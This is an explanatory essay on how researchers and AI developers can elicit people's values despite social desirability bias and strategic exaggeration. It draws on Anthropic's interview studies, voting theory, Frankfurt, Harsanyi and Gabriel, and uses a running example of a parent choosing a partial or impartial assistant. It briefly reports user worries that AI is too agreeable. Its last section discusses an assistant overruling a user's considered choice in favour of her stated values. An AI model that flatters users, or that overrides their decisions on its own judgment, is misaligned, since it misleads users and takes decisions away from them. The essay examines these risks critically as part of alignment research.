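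The method also leaves out some of what people want. If a respondent wants the clinic appointment so that she can be seen sooner, her answer counts as a means to an end rather than a value. She could get a card only if she found a nobler motive, such as loyalty to people who depend on her. In the voting stage, GPT-4 writes each story so that the change looks like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result.

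The graph therefore shows what people admire after some reflection, as its designers intended. A developer couldn't use it to estimate how many users want an assistant that takes sides. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) praises the method for filtering out ideological slogans, but it can also filter out plain self-interest.

Other researchers have tried to infer values without asking about them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model extracted people's values from casual conversations, and the researchers compared its results with the participants' own reports. When the two differed, they asked participants whether the model had found a blind spot or made a mistake. Self-image can distort these answers too, because people may more readily accept a correction that flatters them.

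### What Anthropic's interviews can show

Anthropic (2025) tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals and compared some of their answers with records of how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% said they mainly worked with AI on tasks, and 35% said they mainly had it do tasks for them. In the records, people worked with Claude on 47% of tasks and had it do 49% for them.

People may prefer to think of themselves as working with AI rather than handing their work over to it. Anthropic lists social desirability bias among the possible reasons for the gap between the interviews and the records. It also notes that the two covered different people, and that users may revise Claude's work after the conversation ends.

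One figure is also a share of people, while the other is a share of tasks. Suppose 100 people have ten tasks each. If 65 of them collaborate on six of their tasks and the other 35 on three, then 65% can truthfully say they mainly collaborate, although only about half of all the tasks are collaborative. The gap between the two figures could therefore be almost this large even if no one misreported.

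Anthropic's largest study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, has no such records for comparison. It describes interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. The interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions, including what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into a category.

About 19% mainly wanted to do better work, 10% wanted financial independence, and 9% wanted AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty. If most people had been trying to sound noble, we might expect more than 9% to have chosen solving such problems. But few of these wishes are embarrassing to admit. People may have more to hide about whose interests an assistant should put first, which none of the main categories covers.

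Many people began with productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what being more productive would allow them to do, they talked about time with their families. Anthropic treats this as their underlying wish, and for many it probably was. But people may also have felt that cooking with their mother sounded better than getting through their email.

Nearly 11% of interviewees worried that AI is too agreeable. They raised this concern without the interviewer naming it, so it is more informative than a yes to a direct question about flattery. But the interviewees were active Claude users, who aren't representative of the public, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns.

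### Exaggerating to get one's way

People who know that their answers will steer a shared system may exaggerate to pull the result towards what they want, even if they don't care how they look. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses which ways of combining preferences encourage this.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an assistant. Each rates the appointment case from −10 (definitely leave it for someone else) to +10 (definitely book it), and the assistant books the appointment if the average is above zero.

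| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | +2 | +3 | −4 | +0.3 | Books it |
| Carla exaggerates | +2 | +3 | −10 | −1.7 | Leaves it |
| Ana exaggerates too | +10 | +3 | −10 | +1.0 | Books it |

Carla sincerely wants the assistant to leave the appointment and overstates only how strongly she feels, though her answer may look like an attempt to appear moral. Ana makes herself look more selfish than she is, so she is probably not protecting her self-image. If people exaggerate in both directions, the average can be close to the truth even when individual answers are badly wrong.

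A simple vote removes the reason to exaggerate. Ana and Ben outvote Carla two to one, however strongly she says she feels. A random dictatorship, in which the assistant picks one person at random for each decision and does what that person wants, has the same advantage. Carla gets her way a third of the time and can't increase that by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting under either rule, provided people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features.

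They also show that RLHF approaches such a vote if raters always choose the reply they prefer and the training questions resemble those the model later receives. In theory, raters should therefore have less reason to exaggerate when they compare two replies than when they score replies on a scale.

The drawback is that votes don't record how much people care. If Carla really felt −10 because a seriously ill neighbour needed the appointment, and Ana and Ben barely cared, they would still outvote her. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly in such cases compared with the best outcome for the group. The losses were limited in their data, which covered choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

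Even when exaggerating can't get people a better outcome, self-image can still distort their answers. Suppose the appointment is worth $50 to someone and thinking of themselves as generous is worth $1. In a random dictatorship with three people, their vote has a one in three chance of deciding the outcome, so voting to give the appointment away costs them about $17 on average, and they vote for what they want. With 1,000 people, the chance is one in 1,000 and the generous vote costs five cents on average, so they vote to give the appointment away. The more people share a system, the less each person loses on average by giving the flattering answer.

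Both motives could affect interviews by AI developers. Before people agree to take part, Anthropic tells them how it plans to use their responses, and it invited Claude users to the large study with a promise to use the results to improve its models. People who wanted to influence Claude therefore had a reason to overstate their complaints, and those who wanted to feel public-spirited could do so without giving anything up.

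Researchers could separate strategic exaggeration from self-image bias by telling some people that the system will average their ratings and others that it will count their votes. If people give more extreme answers only when the system averages them, they are probably exaggerating to get their way. Self-image should affect both groups, so strategy doesn't explain a flattering bias that remains when people vote.

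### Which techniques could supply training data?

A developer who wants to adapt an assistant to each user needs to know what that user wants. A list experiment can't provide this, because it only estimates what share of a group holds a view.

Suppose a perfectly accurate list experiment shows that 60 of 100 users want a partial assistant, but only 40 say so in their individual ratings. The developer then knows that 20 of the 60 users who asked for an impartial assistant want a partial one, but not which 20. Changing 20 of those 60 answers at random would correct about seven and spoil about 13. The total would be right, but the developer would be wrong about roughly 27 users instead of 20.

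An accurate group rate can still help a developer choose a single rule for everyone, but list experiments often produce inaccurate rates. Personal models need repeated choices from each user. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, estimated each participant's preferences from their own choices.

None of the studies described here compares these techniques on the same question about how an AI system should behave. Developers therefore have to rely on evidence about voting, taxes, lotteries and charity, where people may misreport for different reasons.

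Some researchers use language models as simulated respondents, which would be a cheap way to try out all the techniques. In an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Johannes Eichstaedt says that early studies reproduced the results of human experiments fairly well. But he, Aadesh Salecha and others found that the models had a desirability bias of their own. Once the models had been given enough questions to identify a standard personality test, their answers shifted towards traits people admire, with higher scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower scores for neuroticism.

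The shift was larger than anything Eichstaedt had seen in people. Changing the order or wording of the questions didn't reduce it, and reversing the scales reduced it only a little. The researchers suspect that the models learned this behaviour from human writing and from human ratings. They tested older models, and newer ones may answer differently.

If 40% of the answers from simulated respondents favored a partial assistant, the simulation could be reproducing what people say, adding a bias of its own, or both. Researchers also can't attach a real penalty to the flattering answer, such as losing an appointment, because a simulated respondent has no appointment.

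## Is the less moralized answer the one an AI system should follow?

The techniques covered so far assume that each person has one latent value, and that an answer that sounds more moral than that value is an error to remove. Bénabou and Henkel build this into their model of self-image by representing a trait such as generosity as a fixed quantity, θ, which stands for "who the person truly is". They accept that preferences change, but keep θ fixed to study how people's beliefs about themselves change.

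Suppose Nadia tells researchers that all lives count equally. They then let her set up an AI assistant, and she chooses the setting that favours her family. When a clinic has one appointment left, the assistant books it for her son, although a stranger needs it more. If Nadia has a single set of values, θ, her choice is probably a better guide to it than her statement, because only the choice had consequences.

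The two answers may not conflict, though. Nadia can believe that every life has equal worth and also that parents should look after their own children first. Researchers could ask how she would feel if the stranger's assistant had taken the appointment from her son. If she would accept that as fair, her view is consistent and neither answer needs correcting. The case is harder if Nadia thinks her assistant should treat everyone equally and still chooses one that doesn't.

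### When the answer states an aspiration

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such an addict can truthfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". A willing addict is glad to have the craving. A "wanton", in Frankfurt's terms, has no preference about which desire he acts on.

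All three take the drug, so a researcher who looks only at their choices can't tell them apart. Nadia could likewise be choosing the family setting reluctantly, gladly or without any view about her own motives. Her statement that all lives count equally is some evidence that she is reluctant. If she is, a technique that dismissed the statement as an attempt to look moral would discard the part of her answer she most identifies with, and the assistant would be acting on an impulse she wishes she didn't have.

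This defence of the moral answer has a weakness, because second-order desires can be flattering too. Frankfurt (2005) later described how people notice what they feel and then approve or disapprove of it, wanting to stay as they are or to be different. Wanting to be a fairer person takes no effort and may feel almost as good as being one. Second-order desires can also conflict. Nadia might wish she were more impartial and also think she would be a worse mother if she felt no pull towards her son. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt raises this problem in his later articles and asks which attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. Nadia may not identify wholeheartedly with either her wish to be more impartial or her wish to keep feeling that pull.

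Researchers could test how serious the aspiration is by offering to let Nadia lock the assistant on the impartial setting for six months. An unwilling addict has a reason to accept such a lock. But accepting it is also an easy way to feel virtuous, so researchers would learn more from whether she renews it after the assistant has given away an appointment her son wanted.

### Who decides what counts as weakness?

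Someone still has to judge whether Nadia's choice was a lapse or showed what she really values. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses the philosopher Joshua Knobe's example of a man called Pierpont, whose church taught him to condemn his own homosexual urges. According to Knobe, members of the public tend to say the urges reveal who Pierpont really is, while most philosophers would look to his deeply held commitments.

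Research suggests that such judgements depend heavily on what the observer thinks is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for example from unpatriotic to patriotic or from sexist to egalitarian. They rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from a true self that had always been there.

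| Kind of change | Average rating by liberals | Average rating by conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Towards liberal values | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Towards conservative values | 4.9 | 6.6 |

Both groups read the same stories, so the characters can't explain the differences between the groups. The political pattern was much stronger than in the original study, while the general preference for good changes was more modest. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four improvements to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four changes for the worse. The preference reversed in one story about a boss, where 44% attributed a change for the better to the true self and 59% attributed a change for the worse to it.

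Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, connect such beliefs to judgements about what a person values and whether they have shown weakness of will. These are the judgements researchers have to make about Nadia. Researchers with different values may reach opposite conclusions, and each would feel that they had discovered a fact about her. One who admires impartiality may see her statement as her real value and her choice as a lapse, while one who admires family loyalty may see the choice as genuine and the statement as something society taught her to say.

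None of these studies asked researchers to interpret survey answers, so this is an extrapolation. But the tendency seems widespread. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes* reports it even among people with a low opinion of humanity, and in three cultures that emphasize interdependence. However, the four studies in *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits*, with 2,911 participants, suggest that people don't always think a moral life brings someone closest to their true self.

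Researchers who study social desirability bias usually presume the opposite, that the less admirable answer is the real one. This helps them avoid being fooled by flattering answers, but it is no better as evidence about a particular person. A fairer procedure would hide the content of the two answers from the people judging them. The judges would learn that Nadia stated one policy and chose another, how long she thought about each, what she knew at the time and whether she later changed her mind, but not which policy was impartial.

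### When the question creates the preference

There may also be no settled value for the judges to find. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

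On this view, a survey about the worth of lives leads Nadia to form an impartial preference, and a settings page with her son's name on it leads her to form one that favors him. A list experiment or a price list might produce other preferences. If two methods gave different results, researchers could no longer conclude that at least one was wrong.

A milder version leaves something for researchers to measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest modelling a decision in three stages: people evaluate the options by separate values, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. Suppose Nadia's evaluations stay the same throughout, with the impartial assistant four points better for fairness and the partial one four points better for loyalty. If the survey leads her to give fairness double weight, the impartial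 assistant wins by four points, and if the settings page leads her to give loyalty double weight, the partial one wins by the same margin.

Nadia may also be unable to weigh fairness against loyalty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which a person neither prefers one option nor likes both equally. If she liked the two assistants equally, a $5 discount on either one should lead her to choose it, but if fairness and loyalty are too different for her to compare, the discount may make no difference. A forced choice or a price list would still make her answer, and researchers would record a preference she doesn't have.

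Some answers reflect more than the method used to get them. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing something changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Dickinson found that answers to trolley problems predicted what people did years later. However, people asked repeatedly about the same kidney patients often changed their minds. The extent to which a latent value exists probably varies between people and subjects. If Nadia gives the same answer when researchers vary the wording, order and format, treating her as having a latent value is a reasonable simplification.

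People continue to construct their values after AI developers have collected the data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training on people's ratings fixes the target when the ratings are collected, while users and the world keep changing. A few years with an assistant that always puts her family first could make Nadia more partial. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to govern how their systems influence what people come to want, and to favour changes that people endorse on reflection. But somebody would have to decide which changes qualify, and the research on true selves suggests that whoever decides would approve of the changes that match their own values.

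### Real wishes that perhaps should not count

Even an accurate measure of a wish wouldn't show that anyone should act on it. The economist John Harsanyi thought that morality requires maximizing the satisfaction of people's preferences, but he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that goodwill towards a person doesn't extend to the part of them that wants to hurt others. People do have such wishes. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games in which people accept a loss just to make someone else worse off.

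Nadia's wish passes this test, because she wants her son to see a doctor and has nothing against the stranger. A neighbour who, out of spite, wanted the stranger turned away might choose the same setting. Researchers could tell the two motives apart by asking whether the assistant should still take the appointment if her son no longer needed it.

Harsanyi also distinguished people's ethical preferences, which they form by considering everyone impartially, from their personal preferences, which guide their own lives. Nadia's statement looks like an ethical preference and her choice like a personal one, so neither has to be a distorted version of the other. In Harsanyi's theory, an impartial judgement also depends on honest information about personal preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the theorem behind this theory. Under certain assumptions about rationality, a system that must prefer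 whatever everyone prefers has to rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal.

Suppose an appointment is worth 80 to Nadia's son and 60 to a stranger. An impartial system should give it to her son. If Nadia modestly reports that it is worth 40 to him, the system gives it to the stranger and the total benefit is lower. A system meant to treat people equally therefore depends on candid reports of what they want for themselves, because if everyone gave impartial answers, it would have no individual preferences to weigh.

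Other kinds of preference raise a similar problem. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses "laundering" political, moral and altruistic preferences as well as antisocial ones. The case for removing altruistic wishes is that including them can mean counting some people twice. If Nadia's son has six relatives who want him to get the appointment, and the stranger lives alone, the total is seven wishes against one. Without the relatives' wishes, it is one against one, and the system can then compare how ill the two patients are. The same argument would remove Nadia's wish that strangers get equal treatment, since that is also a preference about what happens to other people.

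Laundering gives a lot of power to whoever does it. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) objects that Harsanyi's exclusion of choices people make rashly or in strong excitement is inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. A developer who ignored Nadia's choice because she was frightened for her son could ignore almost any choice a parent makes about a sick child. Correcting answers for self-image bias carries the same risk if developers decide for themselves which answers to correct.

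### Rules that people must defend to each other

So far, Nadia has been choosing her own assistant. If she were helping to write a rule for every assistant, the wish to look good in front of others might improve her answer. She couldn't expect a stranger to accept "my son should come first because he is mine", so she would have to offer a reason they could both accept.

Gabriel (2020) takes this approach to shared AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He argues that because people hold different reasonable views about morality, building one person's doctrine into a powerful technology would be a form of domination. He looks instead for principles that people could endorse for different reasons, and considers human rights a promising example. But having to justify a rule doesn't always lead to impartiality. Nadia could defend the rule "Every assistant may favour its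 user's family" to a stranger, because it gives the stranger's assistant the same permission.

She could also support an impartial rule but choose a partial assistant without being dishonest or weak. Suppose two families want the same appointment. One needs it urgently, and it is worth 100 to them. The other needs it for something routine, and it is worth 40 to them. Each family is equally likely to be the urgent one. An impartial assistant lets the other family have the appointment when their need is urgent, and a partial one never does. If both assistants claim the appointment, the clinic picks at random. The table shows what Nadia's family can expect on average.

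| Nadia's assistant | The other family's assistant is impartial | The other family's assistant is partial |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 50 | 25 |
| Partial | 60 | 35 |

Whatever the other family does, Nadia's family gains 10 by having a partial assistant. But both families get 50 if a rule makes all assistants impartial, and only 35 if everyone chooses for themselves. Even if she cared about nobody outside her family, she would have good reason to vote for the rule, and to pick the partial setting if there were no rule. A real choice between assistants therefore wouldn't reveal her true view of the rule.

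### What flattering answers can cost

The same table shows the danger of taking moral answers at face value. If a company makes its assistant impartial because people said they wanted that, and other companies don't, its users get 25 instead of the 35 a partial assistant would have got them. Users who only liked the sound of impartiality will switch, leaving those who meant it to keep giving up appointments to those who left.

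Some families can lose more than others even if nobody is able to switch. A family that can pay for a private doctor loses little when its assistant gives way, while a family that depends on the clinic may lose weeks of treatment. The first family can therefore praise equal treatment without giving up much. If both families say that all lives count equally, a developer who adds up their answers won't see this difference.

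Relying on moral answers also favours people who are good at giving them. An interviewer, or a model that summarizes interviews, may give more weight to someone who explains her view in terms of fairness and universal principles than to someone who says "he's my son". Gabriel's discussion of published AI ethics codes suggests that this imbalance already affects who gets heard. He cites a review of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues. Companies and private industry had produced the largest share, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The codes used many of the same words, such as "fairness", but differed on what those words required.

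These objections don't show that developers should always follow what people choose for themselves. Many people who would pay less tax if it were voluntary still want everyone to have to pay. Similarly, someone who refuses to make a sacrifice alone might accept it under a rule that binds others too. Researchers could ask about such a rule directly. Instead of asking Nadia whether all lives count equally, they could ask whether she would support a rule that applied to every assistant and meant her family would miss, on average, one appointment a year that they wanted. Her answer might still be flattering, but she would have to consider what her son would lose.

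### Which preferences should an assistant serve?

Gabriel sets out six things that an AI system could align with. Nadia's case shows how far they can diverge.

| What the assistant follows | What it would probably do for Nadia |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Favour her family, since she chose that setting |
| Her intentions | Favour her family, except in cases she clearly didn't have in mind, such as taking an ambulance from someone who is dying |
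| Her revealed preferences | Favour her family for as long as her behaviour suggests that she wants this |
| Her informed preferences | Do what she would choose if she knew how ill both patients were |
| Her interests | Get her son treated, unless this harms her in some other way |
| Values, as she or her society defines them | Do what it morally ought to do, which may be to treat both patients equally |

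The techniques in the earlier sections mostly aim to measure revealed preferences or something close to them. Gabriel doubts that these preferences have much authority, because people choose things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and adapt to deprivation. Adaptation can also make a selfless answer misleading. If Nadia had spent her life at the back of the queue, she might choose the impartial assistant because she had stopped expecting anything better for her son. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

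Using informed preferences would correct some of these mistakes. But Gabriel points out that a developer then has to apply a "corrective lens" to people's actual choices, and that a well-informed person can still want something cruel. He favours principles based on values, chosen through a process that people with different moral views could accept as fair. Klingefjord and colleagues object that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice.

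Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop using preferences as the target. They argue that an assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. It would still need to learn its user's preferences, but only to do that job well. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It respects its user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it respects other people. It might tell Nadia that another patient seems to need the appointment more, ask what she wants to do, and follow her answer within limits that apply to everyone.

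This also changes how to interpret the ratings developers use for training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters usually judge whether a reply meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, not whether it is what they would want for themselves. A rater who rates the impartial reply higher but would choose a partial assistant at home may be applying the standard correctly. The rating would be biased only if the developer wanted to know what the rater would choose at home.

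The approach has two weak points. An assistant that puts Nadia's values ahead of her requests could use one sentence from a survey to overrule a choice she had thought about carefully. If people negotiate the standards by saying how a good assistant should behave, they face the same temptation to sound better than they are. A trial period would help with both. People could agree on a standard, live with it for several months, see which appointments they and others gained or lost because of it, and then vote on whether to keep it.
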